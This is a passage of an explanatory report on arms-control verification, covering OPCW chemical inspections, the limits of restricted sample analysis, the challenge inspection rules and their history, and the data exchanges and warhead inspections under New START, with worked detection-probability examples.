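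Companies also benefit from facility agreements, which correspond to the Subsidiary Arrangements in nuclear safeguards. For a Schedule 2 plant, the state and the OPCW normally have to conclude one within 90 days of the first inspection. It sets out which areas inspectors will visit and how they will take samples, so that the company doesn't have to argue about access at every inspection. Plants that make Schedule 3 or unscheduled chemicals have an agreement only if the state asks for one.

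### What the instruments may show

At a chemical plant, an inspector can learn more from an instrument than from looking around. The OPCW's main instrument is a gas chromatograph joined to a mass spectrometer. It separates a sample into its compounds, breaks the molecules of each into fragments and measures the fragments' masses. Software then identifies each compound by searching a library for the same pattern of masses. With a large enough library, an analyst could work out much of a company's recipe from a few drops.

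Under the treaty, a company or government representative takes the sample while the inspectors watch, and the inspection team analyses it on site where possible. The inspectors may only bring equipment that member states have approved. OPCW scientific advisers recommended additions to this equipment, changes to the organic-plant thresholds, and new database entries. A later paper for the OPCW's Executive Council lists all three among the questions for the organisation's political bodies to decide.

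The inspectors' library is the OPCW Central Analytical Database. The first conference of member states adopted its contents in May 1997. That version, set out in OPCW (1997), covers 80 members of sarin's chemical family and seven ordinary compounds, including the pesticide malathion. Inspectors could use the data on the ordinary compounds only to check that the instrument was working.

The OPCW's own laboratory and its partner laboratories produce the data for new entries, a group of outside experts validates them, and the Director-General sends them to the Executive Council. The OPCW's *Lists of Newly Validated Data on Non-Scheduled Chemicals* (2025) describes the round that ended in July 2025, in which any member state could raise concerns before the council met. None did, and the council approved the new data, which covered riot control agents as well as by-products and breakdown products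 of warfare agents.

Inspectors cannot always use all of the approved data. The latest version of the database, which OPCW (2026) announced in January, comes with a smaller edition for use on site. Software lets the team select parts of that edition for each inspection, but the team may use data on unscheduled chemicals only if the inspected state agrees. A state can therefore stop inspectors from searching for unscheduled breakdown products that a banned agent might leave behind.

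Some companies also insist on a "restricted" mode of analysis, according to the OPCW's *Sampling and Analysis*, a poster from about 2014. In open mode, the analyst can see every compound in the sample and compare them with large commercial libraries. In restricted mode, which American diplomats called "blinded", the software reports only matches with the permitted database entries.

Suppose the ink factory is secretly making a new nerve agent that is on no schedule. The sample contains forty compounds, including the agent, but the software shows only thiodiglycol, which the factory has declared. The inspectors correctly report that they found no undeclared scheduled chemicals. They would also miss an unlisted precursor, or a scheduled chemical whose fingerprint was not yet in the database. This last gap exists because the schedules cover whole families of compounds and, according to the OPCW's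 poster, the database may lack the one a plant is making.

Restricted analysis could also hurt an honest company. An industrial impurity can look like a scheduled chemical, and an analyst who can't consult the commercial libraries has fewer ways to find the innocent explanation. A leaked cable, reproduced in Scoop's *Cablegate*, records American diplomats asking the secretariat how it would resolve such a case and how much of the burden would fall on the factory. They also doubted that the treaty's general clause on sampling was enough by itself to justify asking for a sample, but the secretariat held that it was.

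The case for so much restriction is weaker than it was in 1989. In 2003, the OPCW's scientific advisers told the treaty's first review conference that on-site analysis as then practised did not threaten commercial secrets, and that the database should include certain unscheduled chemicals. But they were judging the existing procedures, and an open search of every sample would reveal more. In 2017, the Executive Council approved data on some unscheduled chemicals, subject to the inspected state's consent.

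### Does a list of known agents miss new ones?

Critics of the schedules argue that they describe the weapons of the past. A government that wants to cheat can develop an unlisted agent, which won't appear in its declarations or in the inspectors' software. The March 2018 attack in Salisbury, England, showed that this danger was real. OPCW analysts confirmed that the attackers had used an unscheduled toxic chemical, according to a decision text published by the Government of Canada. A second exposure nearby that June led to a death. Member states added this type of agent, known as Novichok, to Schedule 1 in 2019.

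Article II of the treaty, not the schedules, defines what a chemical weapon is, using a rule known as the general purpose criterion. Any toxic chemical or precursor is a chemical weapon unless it is intended for a permitted purpose, such as industry, medicine or protection against chemical weapons, and the types and quantities are consistent with that purpose. Chlorine is on none of the three schedules, and a town can lawfully store tonnes of it to treat its water, but it becomes a chemical weapon if an army puts it in a shell. The agent used in Salisbury was therefore illegal as a weapon even before it was added to the schedules.

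This answers the criticism as it applies to the ban, because a state gains no legal right to an agent by inventing it, and the criterion will never need updating. But the criterion depends on intention, which no instrument can measure, and it gives routine inspectors nothing to search for. Their specific task at most plants is to confirm that no Schedule 1 chemical is present. In Salisbury, investigators already had victims and a reason to look for an unknown poison. Inspectors using restricted software on a routine visit to the laboratory that made it would probably have found nothing.

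Inspectors have some ways to notice an unlisted agent. They can ask why an ink factory needs air filters fit for a nerve agent plant, or why it buys far more of an ingredient than its output requires. During its trial inspection, the Netherlands drew up a list of features that might show a plant could make chemical weapons. In 1989, East Germany suggested an open list of suspicious chemicals that would trigger brief checks at the plants making them, but the treaty has no such list. Each government must enforce the general purpose criterion on its own territory, through its own laws and police. If the government itself cheats, other states have to find the evidence, and can then ask for an explanation or a challenge inspection.

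## How did "anytime, anywhere" chemical inspections become managed ones?

Routine inspections cover only declared places, so negotiators in Geneva also wanted challenge inspections, which could take place anywhere. The United Kingdom's *Verification and Compliance* (February 1984) called them essential because routine inspections would not necessarily reveal a breach. The negotiators took eight more years to settle the rules for challenge inspections, which no state has ever requested.

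### The American offer of 1984

On 18 April 1984, Vice President George Bush presented an American draft treaty to the Conference on Disarmament. He said that chemical shells look almost exactly like ordinary ones, and that plants that make poison gas look like plants that make commercial chemicals. Inspectors could confirm that a state had destroyed the stocks it declared, but not that it had declared all of them. The Conference's *Final Record of the Two Hundred and Sixtieth Plenary Meeting* (1984) gives Bush's solution, an "open invitation" under which each party would let international inspectors into all its military sites, and every other site its government owned or controlled, at short notice. Bush admitted that such openness would have drawbacks and said that the United States would accept them.

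*Still Rudderless*, Smithson's 1999 essay on the treaty's first two years, calls the proposal "nothing short of revolutionary". When it was made, the superpowers were still checking their agreements with satellites and spies, and had not yet carried out even routine inspections of each other's weapons sites.

The Soviet Union could fairly complain that the invitation would have exposed all of its chemical factories, because the state owned them, while private American companies could have kept inspectors out. A Soviet account on the Marxists Internet Archive describes a journalist raising this with the State Department the day after Bush's speech and getting no coherent answer. Non-aligned and Western countries with nationalised industries would have had the same problem. The final treaty covers private property as well.

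People came to sum up the American position as "anywhere, any time, with no right of refusal". Covington, a colonel who was the senior chemical officer on the US Joint Staff, insisted in *Chem Inspection* that this went well beyond what Washington had meant. Bush's speech partly supports his claim, since it left out private property, but it mentioned no limits on what inspectors could see inside a military base.

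For three years the Soviet Union refused to make such inspections compulsory, which the Christian Science Monitor's *ARMS CONTROL. New Soviet proposals on chemical weapons and arms in space* describes as one of the chief obstacles to a ban. On 6 August 1987 the Soviet foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, told the conference that Moscow would accept them. FAS soon expected a treaty requiring states to allow an inspection within 48 hours of a request, with no right to refuse.

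As long as Moscow refused inspections, Western governments could demand complete openness without preparing for it themselves. Once Moscow agreed, they had to consider that inspectors might arrive at their own nuclear sites with an observer from the accusing country. American officials changed their minds in the same way that year in the talks on intermediate-range missiles.

### What Britain learned by inspecting itself

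Hansard (1989), the record of Parliament, reports that Britain started a programme of trial inspections at its own military sites and that a minister presented a paper on it in Geneva in June 1989. The aim was to find out whether Britain could show that it was complying while protecting its national security, particularly at sensitive sites (Hansard, 1990).

Cooper, a technical adviser to the British delegation, describes what happened in six of these exercises. In the early ones, the hosts conceded access gradually. Inspectors who had argued their way into a building and found it empty became more suspicious and asked for more access. The British then tried letting the inspectors choose.

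At a Royal Air Force station that stored nuclear weapons, the hosts invited the inspectors to pick any 20 percent of the visible bunkers. Some of the bunkers they picked contained nuclear weapons, so the inspectors waited outside while staff covered the features they wanted to hide. Staff going in and out had to show that they were not removing anything. The inspectors had no instrument that could show what the weapons contained, so they took reassurance from the fact that the hosts could not have predicted their choice. The inspectors also could not form an overall picture of what the station stored.

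The hosts used the same method in a building where Britain designed and made parts for nuclear weapons. They divided it into about forty zones, which did not always match the rooms, and let the inspectors enter up to 20 percent of them. They also covered some equipment and areas, but only those they considered too small to hide anything relevant to the treaty. Cooper reports that the team could not work out what the building was for, even though one of the inspectors was a nuclear scientist.

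Cooper thought that the free choice of zones practically ruled out chemical weapons anywhere in the building. This is too strong. If inspectors enter eight zones out of forty and the host has hidden chemical weapons in one, they have a 20 percent chance of finding them. If the weapons are spread over five zones, the chance of missing all five is

(32/40) × (31/39) × (30/38) × (29/37) × (28/36) ≈ 0.31

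so the inspectors would find something about 69 percent of the time. Random choice works well against a large stockpile and poorly against a single hidden room. It may still deter a government that cannot afford to be caught, because the host has to decide where to hide things before it knows where the inspectors will go.

John Walker of the British Foreign Office later told a workshop that a host can offer some form of access to any building, however sensitive (Tucker, 2002, *The Conduct of Challenge Inspections Under the Chemical Weapons Convention*). He also warned hosts against being too helpful, because that made inspectors in the trials suspect that someone was leading them around.

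Other governments also held trials. France inspected one of its own ammunition depots in June 1990, though it chose one that was "not particularly sensitive". Polish inspectors visited two Soviet depots in Poland and found no trace of chemical weapons, according to a record of the Conference on Disarmament. Britain and Germany carried out joint exercises. In 1990 delegates agreed to use the term "inspection on request", which sounded less hostile, but the final treaty went back to "challenge".

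### Washington asks for limits

In May 1991 Bush, by then president, dropped two demands that had held up the talks for years: a right to retaliate with chemical weapons, and a right to keep 2 percent of the US stockpile until every state able to make such weapons had joined the treaty. Covington wrote that this left challenge inspection as the only major obstacle.

On 15 July the United States proposed a new scheme, with Britain, Japan and Australia as co-sponsors. The challenged state could negotiate for up to six and a half days over the site's boundary and access inside it. It would have the final say on what inspectors saw, but if it closed an area, it would have to satisfy them in some other way. Covington acknowledges that the sponsors deliberately weighted the plan towards national security.

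Trials at American sites show which secrets were at risk. In one, analysts could work out classified ingredients of a rocket fuel from samples taken only from the outside of the propellant plant. In September 1990, a trial team visited a Monsanto herbicide plant in Louisiana with a chemical engineer told to spy. The engineer deduced part of the production process by looking around and reading the plant's records. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *U.S. Capability to Monitor Compliance with the Chemical Weapons Convention* (1994) recounts both cases and gives the government's reply to the second, that a real inspector would be more closely supervised and have other work to do, whereas the engineer had two and a half days to spy.

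American lawyers also worried that inspections might violate the US Constitution. It protects people and companies against unreasonable searches, and international inspectors would arrive without a warrant. Carnahan's *Chemical Arms Control, Trade Secrets, and the Constitution* noted in 1991 that commentators were increasingly raising such doubts, and argued that the United States had to resolve them to keep leading the talks.

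The US allies France and Germany criticised the new plan as too weak, while China and the non-aligned states supported it. Covington found that support surprising and does not explain it, but those governments may have had sites of their own to protect. In London, the MP Harry Cohen asked whether the government still believed in inspections "anytime, anywhere, without right of refusal". The minister replied that "intrusive challenge inspections" would be essential, but did not use Cohen's phrase (Hansard, 1991).

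After further consultations, the chairman of the negotiating committee produced a four-page text that October, and delegates completed the treaty in September 1992. The American government later told the Senate committee that the final rules on challenge inspection "largely" reflected its own proposal, although they gave a host less time than it had wanted, four and a half days, before inspectors must be let in. In *The Chemical Weapons Convention*, a Heritage Foundation paper opposing the treaty, Spring (1996) describes the retreat from "any time, anywhere" as a unilateral American concession. That description is odd, because American officials had wanted the limits to protect American sites.

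### The inspection clock

Part X of the treaty's Verification Annex contains the rules for challenge inspections, and member states can't change it by the simplified procedure they use for most technical details. The text is on the US government's Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site as *Challenge Inspections Pursuant to Article IX*. Most of the deadlines in Part X run from when the inspection team reaches the point of entry, usually an airport.

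| Step | Limit |
|---|---|
| Director-General acknowledges the request | Within 1 hour |
| Host learns the location of the site | At least 12 hours before the team arrives |
| Host starts recording vehicles that leave the site | Within 12 hours of arrival |
| Host accepts the requested boundary or proposes another | Within 24 hours of arrival |
| Team reaches the site | Within 36 hours of arrival, or 24 for a declared facility |
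| Talks at the site over the boundary end | Within 72 hours of reaching it |
| Team gets inside the requested boundary | Within 108 hours of arrival |
| Inspection ends | After 84 hours, unless the host agrees to more |
| Team submits a preliminary report | Within 72 hours of returning to its headquarters |
| Host receives the draft final report | Within 20 days of the end of the inspection |

Suppose one government suspects another of filling shells with sarin in a warehouse on an army base. The accusing government sends a request to the Director-General and the Executive Council. The request must name the host country and the point of entry, describe the size and type of site, say which rule the host may have broken, and give the evidence. It also names an observer, who travels at the accusing government's expense. The exact location can come later, as long as the host learns it at least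 12 hours before the inspectors land. Nobody from either country may be on the inspection team.

The requesting government draws the perimeter it wants the inspectors to enter. The line must run at least 10 metres outside any building and can't cut through a security fence. If the host objects, it can propose a larger perimeter, which must contain the whole of the requested one and should normally stay close to it. The host and the inspectors have until 24 hours after the inspectors arrive to agree. If they fail, the host takes the inspectors to its proposed perimeter, where negotiations can continue for another 72 hours. If they still disagree, the host's perimeter becomes final.

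The host can therefore win this dispute just by waiting, but it gains little. It still has at most 108 hours after the team arrives, 36 to reach the site and 72 for talks, before it must give access within the perimeter that the accusing government requested. The 12 hours' notice brings the total to five days between learning the location and letting anyone in, if the host uses every delay.

A guilty host would want to use those days to empty the warehouse. The negotiators tried to prevent this with exit monitoring. The host must keep a record of vehicles leaving the site, such as traffic logs, photographs or video, or let some of the inspectors keep one. Once the team arrives, it films and logs the exits itself and may look inside departing vehicles, subject to the host's right to protect secrets. It may not search people or their private cars. If the host gets the minimum notice and begins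 its records at the last permitted moment, trucks can leave for 24 hours before anyone has to record them.

While they wait, the inspectors may work in a strip up to 50 metres wide around the perimeter. They can point instruments inward, sample air, soil and waste water, and wipe surfaces for traces. A host that has driven the shells away may have left traces of sarin in the drains. But samples from outside the fence also revealed the rocket fuel in the American trial, and the Senate committee expected some secrets to leak this way.

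Before the inspectors go in, the host gives them a briefing and a map and points out anything it considers sensitive and unrelated to chemical weapons. The inspectors then write a plan showing which areas they want to enter. At declared facilities, the briefing and the discussion of the plan together can take no more than three hours. Walker stressed that the 84 hours of inspection run continuously, including nights.

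Afterwards the team must leave the country as quickly as it can. The host can ask the secretariat to omit confidential details unrelated to chemical weapons from the report. But the report must describe how much access and cooperation the inspectors received, so a host can't easily hide that it kept them out of a room.

### What the host may hide

Within the perimeter, inspectors and host negotiate access to each place. The treaty obliges the host to allow "the greatest degree of access", taking account of any constitutional rules on property and searches. Among other measures, the host may:

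- remove sensitive papers from offices
- cover displays, stores and equipment, including computers
- log off computers and switch off devices that show data
- limit the analysis of samples to whether they contain scheduled chemicals or the products these break down into
- let inspectors choose a set number or percentage of buildings, or of the areas inside a sensitive building, at random
- in exceptional cases, admit only individual inspectors to certain parts of the site.

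Several of these come almost word for word from Cooper's account of the British trials. The limit on samples creates the same blind spot for unlisted agents as restricted analysis does on routine visits. The Senate committee thought inspectors were unlikely to discover new weapons under these rules. It wanted procedures that would let them identify unscheduled chemicals, with extraordinary precautions, if necessary, to protect any business information they picked up.

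The host may also take whatever measures are necessary "to protect national security", but the chemical negotiators attached two duties to this right. The host may not use it to conceal a breach, and if the host gives less than full access, it must make every reasonable effort to resolve the suspicion by other means. Five years later, the committee that wrote the Additional Protocol dropped the national security ground from its rules on managed access because it was too vague.

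In the warehouse, the host might refuse to uncover a large object because it is a secret radar. It could instead lift one corner of the cover, let an inspector look into the room from the doorway, or offer other proof that the object has nothing to do with sarin. The host decides how much to uncover. The inspectors should begin with the least intrusive method they think acceptable, and they may not record information that clearly has nothing to do with the suspicion.

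Officials who studied the final text disagreed about whether inspectors could catch violators. American intelligence agencies warned that a host could defeat an inspection of an undeclared site by using the permitted delays and the rules on managed access. The US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency wrote that a host could at most withhold definitive evidence, and would have to abuse those rules to do so. The Senate committee reported a separate argument for inspections, that inspectors would know when something was wrong even if they could not prove it.

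Both sides cited Iraq, where UN inspectors had much wider rights. Lieutenant Colonel Karen Jansen, who had led a team there, wrote that a trained inspector has little difficulty telling when something is wrong, even after the host has had months to clean up, and that demanding a "smoking gun" was shortsighted. The intelligence agencies pointed out that after years of inspections, nobody could say exactly how many chemical weapons Iraq had made. These claims are compatible, since Jansen was writing about grounds for suspicion and the agencies about a full account. Under the treaty, inspectors only have to establish facts about a particular suspicion, and the host has to make every reasonable effort to clear it up. Jansen's experience is more relevant to that narrower task, although Jansen's teams did not have to give 12 hours' notice or wait 108 hours outside a site.

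### A vote to stop or a vote to start

The Executive Council can cancel a challenge inspection only if three quarters of all its members (31 of 41) vote to do so within 12 hours of receiving the request. Otherwise the inspection goes ahead. *The CWC challenge inspection scheme*, a law journal article, stresses that the challenged state has no right to refuse.

The rule was a compromise. American negotiators did not want other governments to be able to block a request from Washington, and argued that managed access gave enough protection against frivolous requests. Other governments wanted some way to screen requests and got one, but the American government thought that the council would rarely manage to use it. The Senate committee warned that the United States could not rely on the vote to stop an unjustified request to inspect its own sites.

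By contrast, the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996, which has never entered into force, allows an inspection only if at least 30 of the 51 members of its Executive Council vote for it.

The difference matters most when governments abstain. Klotz and Sims (1998), in *The BWC*, call a procedure "red-light" if members vote to stop an inspection and "green-light" if they vote to start one. An abstention has the same effect as a vote for the inspection under a red-light procedure and a vote against it under a green-light one. Suppose that 40 percent of a council favours an inspection, 30 percent opposes it and 30 percent abstains. The inspection takes place under the chemical rule, because only 30 percent voted to stop it and three quarters are needed. It doesn't take place under the test ban rule, which requires 59 percent to vote in favour.

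Many governments would probably abstain. Klotz and Sims found that about 20 percent abstained on average in UN General Assembly votes, and more did when a resolution criticised a particular country. They note that abstentions can let a weak request through under a red light, just as they can block a strong one under a green light. They propose counting only the governments that vote. But this would remove an advantage that the chemical rule offers a state that fears a cover-up. Under that rule, a suspected cheat has to persuade 31 governments to side with it publicly within half a day, while under the test ban rule it needs only 22 of the 51 to withhold their support.

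### The conditions Washington attached

Opponents in the United States made two main arguments against ratifying the treaty. Spring argued that nobody could verify it, and quoted James Woolsey, the director of central intelligence, who told senators in 1994 that he did not have high confidence in detecting violations, "especially on a small scale". Spring also cited estimates that inspections would cost American industry $20 million to $200 million a year, and over $1 billion if the protection of business secrets failed.

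The government largely accepted the first point but thought it set too high a standard for a treaty. Inspections would make cheating riskier and more politically damaging, and an intelligence official described the treaty as "a net plus" for American efforts to track chemical weapons. On secrecy, the government quoted industry representatives, who thought a properly run international agency was no more likely than the US government to leak their information. The opponents' arguments are also in tension, because inspectors with enough access to satisfy Woolsey would have learned more of the secrets that companies wanted to keep.

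The Senate approved the treaty in April 1997, by 74 votes to 26, and attached 28 conditions. Congress passed a law to carry it out in October 1998. Three of the resulting provisions limit what inspectors can do in the United States:

- No sample collected in the country may go to a laboratory abroad.
- If the owner of a site does not consent to a challenge inspection, the government must first get a criminal search warrant, for which a judge has to find probable cause.
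- The President may deny a request to inspect any facility if the inspection might threaten national security.

The warrant requirement is the easiest to defend, since under the treaty hosts must take account of constitutional limits on searches. It could still cause trouble if the accusing government's evidence were secret, because a judge would need to see some of it. The ban on exporting samples addresses a real danger. Kathleen Bailey of the Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, which studied the American trials, had warned that an off-site laboratory could use many more methods of analysis and so learn much more. But the ban also means that the accusing government has to trust results from a laboratory in the accused country.

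The President's power to refuse is much harder to reconcile with the treaty, which lets a host restrict access inside a site but not turn the inspectors away. In 1994 the government had told the Senate committee that parts of some American facilities would have to stay closed, and promised to offer other evidence in those cases. A president could comply with the treaty by using the new power only to close parts of a site and offering other evidence instead, but refusing an inspection outright would violate the treaty even if American law allowed it.

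According to Huang (1998), in *The CWC*, the Secretary of State had urged Congress to leave out provisions that were "not consistent with the Convention and would diminish its effectiveness". Huang, an OPCW official, was fairly relaxed about the exceptions that various governments had claimed. The sampling exceptions conflicted with the intended system, but the secretariat and member states were reaching understandings about such problems. Smithson was much more critical, describing the American law as "spiked with treaty-weakening exemptions".

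Smithson mainly feared that other governments would follow the American example, and by 1999 they had some reason to. Two years after the treaty came into force, the United States had still not declared its chemical industry, and Italy, China, France and Germany were among the states that had threatened to stop inspections on their own territory until it did. American escorts were also strict with inspectors. When OPCW inspectors brought the wrong electrical adapter on an early visit, the escorts would not lend them the right one or let them buy it at a nearby shop, saying it would not be approved equipment.

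## What did the United States and Russia agree to show each other under New START?

The American escorts who would not lend an OPCW team an electrical adapter risked little, because the OPCW has no bases for Americans to inspect. Under New START, the United States and Russia inspected each other directly, so a government that made visiting inspectors' work difficult could expect the same treatment for its own inspectors. Negotiators faced the same pressure when they wrote the disclosure list, since each side would have to show the other whatever it asked to see.

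The treaty limited each country to 1,550 deployed warheads, 700 deployed long-range missiles and bombers, and 800 launchers and bombers in all, including empty launchers. According to the Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance*, the warhead limit was 74 percent below the 6,000 allowed by START I, the 1991 treaty that New START replaced.

### What each side wanted from the old treaty

START I was due to expire in December 2009, and both governments wanted to keep some of its inspections. The Congressional Research Service's *Monitoring and Verification in Arms Control* (2011) says they began far apart on what should replace it. Russia wanted a treaty like START I, with detailed definitions and limits on missiles as well as warheads. The George W. Bush administration preferred something closer to the 2002 Moscow Treaty, under which each side declared its deployed warheads and the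 other had no means of checking. The administration would have added an annex to keep some of START I's monitoring.

In April 2009 Presidents Obama and Medvedev agreed to negotiate a full treaty, and their delegations finished it in March 2010. Rose Gottemoeller led the American delegation and Anatoly Antonov the Russian one, and both included former START I inspectors. Both governments wanted cheaper inspections that disrupted their bases less. They disagreed about telemetry, the data a missile broadcasts during a test flight, because Russia wanted to stop sharing it.

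New START also changed how warheads were counted, which affected what each side had to reveal. START I assigned a fixed number of warheads to each type of missile, so a missile carrying six warheads counted as ten if its type was assigned ten. Under New START, the same missile counted as six. Inspectors therefore needed to look at individual missiles but no longer needed to know how many warheads a type could carry.

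Bombers were an exception. Neither country keeps nuclear weapons loaded on its bombers from day to day, so an actual count would have come to zero. The negotiators instead agreed to count each bomber as one warhead, however many it could carry.

### What the two sides declared

When President Obama asked the Senate to approve the treaty, he also sent it a long official commentary, the *Article-by-Article Analysis of New START Treaty Documents*. It sets out the categories of data in the treaty's Protocol, which included:

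- each side's totals under the three limits
- the missiles, launchers, bombers and warheads at each base
- spare missiles and launchers at storage, repair, training and test sites
- the dimensions of each type of missile, and the features that distinguish nuclear bombers from converted ones
- the sites open to inspection, and a separate list of those that were not.

Each government handed over its first full set of data within 45 days after the treaty took effect in February 2011, and then updated all of it every six months. Between updates, it had five days to report most changes, such as removing a missile from its silo for repair. It didn't have to report changes in warhead numbers until the next update. Each side also gave the other 48 hours' notice before a solid-fuelled missile left the factory, so that the other could watch by satellite.

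Every missile and bomber also had a unique identifier, a serial number that its owner could not change. Under START I, only missiles for mobile launchers needed one, according to the State Department's *Procedures Relating to Unique Identifiers*. Each side marked its weapons in its own way, and the United States planned to use the tail numbers already on its bombers. If an inspector at one base read a number that the database listed at another base, the host had either failed to report a move or brought in a missile that should not have been there.

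Both sides kept some places off limits to inspectors. Submarines spend long periods in shipyards for overhaul, but neither navy could adequately hide sensitive equipment there from foreign inspectors. The negotiators therefore agreed to list a submarine under overhaul as if it were at its home base, which kept the shipyard out of inspections. They accepted this partly because satellites can generally track submarines. They also exempted bombers used only for testing, but limited each side to ten of them. In exceptional circumstances, a government could temporarily close a base to inspectors, such as when it was supporting a military operation elsewhere.

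The public saw very little of the data. Either government could publish the totals for both sides, but site diagrams, coordinates and serial numbers stayed secret unless both agreed to release them. Inspectors could not disclose what they learned, even after they left the job. In the first published totals, reported in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *START Counting*, the United States had 1,800 warheads on 882 deployed missiles and bombers, and Russia had 1,537 on 521. Russia was already below two of the three limits. Both countries met all three by the February 2018 deadline, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The New START Treaty* (2022).

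### Counting the warheads on one missile

The treaty provided for two kinds of inspection. Type One inspections took place at the bases where each side kept its deployed missiles, missile submarines and bombers. To inspect a Russian base with missiles in underground silos, for example, the United States had to give at least 32 hours' notice that a team was coming, but it didn't have to name the base. Unlike a state under nuclear safeguards, Russia needed a serious reason to reject an individual inspector, such as a criminal charge or an earlier breach of the inspection rules.

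Up to ten American inspectors land at one of two agreed points of entry, and within four hours the team leader normally names the base they will inspect. The Russian escort then tells them how many of the base's missiles are present. If fewer than half are present, the team can choose another base served by the same point of entry or go home without using up an inspection.

Once the inspectors name the base, Russia has one hour to restrict activity there. From then on, nobody may take a missile away, open a silo door or start work on the warheads, and no closed vehicle big enough to hold a missile may leave. The inspectors must reach the base within 24 hours of naming it. The hosts brief them for no more than an hour and give them a written list of how many warheads are on each deployed missile there.

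The team leader chooses one missile only after the briefing. The hosts have therefore committed to a figure for every missile before they know which one the inspectors will check, and the freeze prevents them from adjusting the warheads to match. The British had relied on a similar free choice in their trials of chemical inspections.

At the silo, the inspectors use a satellite receiver to confirm that it is the right one. They then watch its rim, and everything that goes near it, from no more than 50 metres away unless the two sides agree otherwise. The hosts may take off the missile's front section, which holds the warheads, and prepare it for viewing in a closed room. Because the hosts could easily remove a warhead at this point, the inspectors check the room for other warheads beforehand, watch or seal the exits while the technicians work, and look around again at the end.

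Covers hide the warheads' exact shape from the inspectors. The inspectors examine the covers beforehand, and measure any rigid ones, because a badly designed cover could disguise the number of warheads underneath. Each inspector then has up to 15 minutes to count the covered cones from no more than five metres away. If the hosts declared six warheads on the missile, there should be six cones.

Both sides sign a report of the count, to which inspectors can add their doubts and the hosts can add explanations. Inspectors may not take photographs, but if a question about an object or a building remains unresolved, the hosts must photograph it when the inspectors ask. Inspectors can also look into one silo that the hosts have declared empty, and they have up to 24 hours to count the spare missiles at the base's maintenance facility and read their serial numbers.

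At a submarine base, inspectors choose one missile tube in the same way. At an air base, they choose up to three bombers and count the nuclear weapons aboard, of which there are normally none.

### What the radiation detector may measure

The inspectors never find out whether the covered cones contain nuclear weapons. They don't need to, because the treaty counts every re-entry vehicle, the cone that carries a weapon back through the atmosphere, as one warhead even if it holds conventional explosives. This definition gave the negotiators a way to verify warhead numbers without letting foreigners measure a warhead.

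Inspectors may still need to know that an object is not a warhead. A missile can carry decoys or ballast next to its warheads, and these don't count towards the limit. If the hosts declare such an object non-nuclear, they must prove it to the inspectors' satisfaction. One way is to show the inspectors readings from a neutron detector, since nuclear warheads give off neutrons and ballast should not.

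The two sides first measure the natural background radiation at least 50 metres from the missile and use it to calculate a comparison number. They then place the detector between 7 centimetres and 2 metres from the object and take two readings. If the average is no higher than the comparison number, they record the object as non-nuclear; otherwise, they record that the average was higher. The hosts may put up shields to block neutrons from nearby warheads, but not between the detector and the object.

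Like the sensor devised for the 1987 missile treaty, the detector can be used to answer only one narrow question. The hosts decide whether to use it or prove their claim another way.

### Inspections away from the main bases

Type Two inspections mostly covered weapons that were not ready for use. Inspectors could visit storage depots, repair plants, test ranges and training sites to count spare missiles and mobile launchers. They could also check that the other side had destroyed or converted the weapons it had removed from its totals, and that it was not misusing sites it had closed.

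A country destroying solid-fuelled missiles or mobile launchers had to collect the remains twice a year and hold them for inspection, so that the other side could examine at least half of each year's total. Most Type Two visits could last up to 24 hours, but visits to confirm destruction or conversion could last up to 12 hours.

Each side could carry out ten Type One and eight Type Two inspections a year, with only one team in the other country at a time. It could inspect at most two Type One bases twice in the same year, so a side that used all ten Type One inspections had to visit at least eight different bases.

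### How much can ten checks find?

Suppose that Russia has misdeclared the warheads on 10 percent of its missiles, and that American inspectors check ten missiles a year, each picked at random from the whole force. Each check has a 90 percent chance of landing on a correctly declared missile. The chance of missing every misdeclared one is

0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35

so the inspectors would catch at least one about 65 percent of the time. After three years and 30 checks, the figure would be 96 percent. If Russia had misdeclared only 2 percent of its missiles, a year of checks would catch one about 18 percent of the time.

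This calculation leaves out several things that affect the real odds. Inspectors choose a base before they choose a missile, and they can't select missiles on submarines that are at sea. Some of the ten visits go to bomber bases. If three do, only seven missile checks are left, and the chance of catching at least one falls to 52 percent. But inspectors don't have to choose at random, and intelligence may suggest where to look. The calculation also assumes that inspectors always count correctly, and it doesn't cover how to resolve a mismatch, which the host might call a clerical error.

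Whether 65 percent is good enough depends on how much a cheat could gain. If Russia had 500 deployed missiles and put one extra warhead on 50 of them, it would gain 50 warheads, or about 3 percent of the limit. American officials have traditionally asked whether they could detect a militarily significant violation in time to respond, and 50 extra warheads would hardly be significant. Adding one warhead to each of 200 missiles would matter more, but ten random checks would then find at least one of those missiles over 99 percent of the time. A cheat would gain more by putting five extra warheads on each of 50 missiles, if they had room, because this would add 250 warheads with no greater risk of discovery than adding 50.

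### What the new treaty left out

Critics in the Senate debate of 2010 compared New START with its predecessor and found much missing.

| | START I | New START |
|---|---|---|
| Flight-test data | Shared for nearly all tests | Shared for no more than five tests a year |
| Missile factories | Permanent monitors at the gate | 48 hours' notice before a missile leaves |
| Serial numbers | Missiles for mobile launchers | All missiles and bombers |
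| Exercises with mobile missiles | Notice of each exercise, and inspections afterwards | Neither |
| "Suspect sites" | Open to inspection | No such inspections |
| Main yearly quotas | 28 inspections | 18 inspections |

The fall from 28 inspections to 18 overstates how much inspection was reduced, because a Type One visit combined the old warhead inspection with parts of the old data inspection. The loss of suspect-site inspections was more serious in principle. Under New START, inspectors could visit only sites the other side had declared, currently or in the past, so neither country could demand to inspect an undeclared site on suspicion, as the chemical treaty allows.

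START I had largely prohibited both sides from encrypting missile telemetry, and they exchanged recordings of it. They needed the data to verify a limit on throw-weight, the load a missile can carry, and to see how many warheads each type of missile released in tests. New START had no throw-weight limit and counted the warheads actually on each missile. The defence secretary, Robert Gates, therefore said the United States did not need Russian telemetry to verify the treaty, although American intelligence agencies had found it useful.

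Russia argued that sharing telemetry had become unfair. It was testing new missiles, while the United States only occasionally tested old ones, so sharing revealed much more about Russia. According to press reports cited by the Congressional Research Service, the two sides began to settle the dispute in January 2010, when the US national security adviser, James Jones, and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, Michael Mullen, went to Moscow. The Americans gave up the general ban on encryption, and the Russians agreed to share data from a few tests.

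Under the final text, both sides share data on the same number of launches each year, up to five. Each country chooses which of its own launches to share data on and may encrypt the rest, so it can withhold data on its most interesting tests. The exchange was therefore a weak check on what Russia was developing, and its supporters mainly valued it as a way to build confidence.

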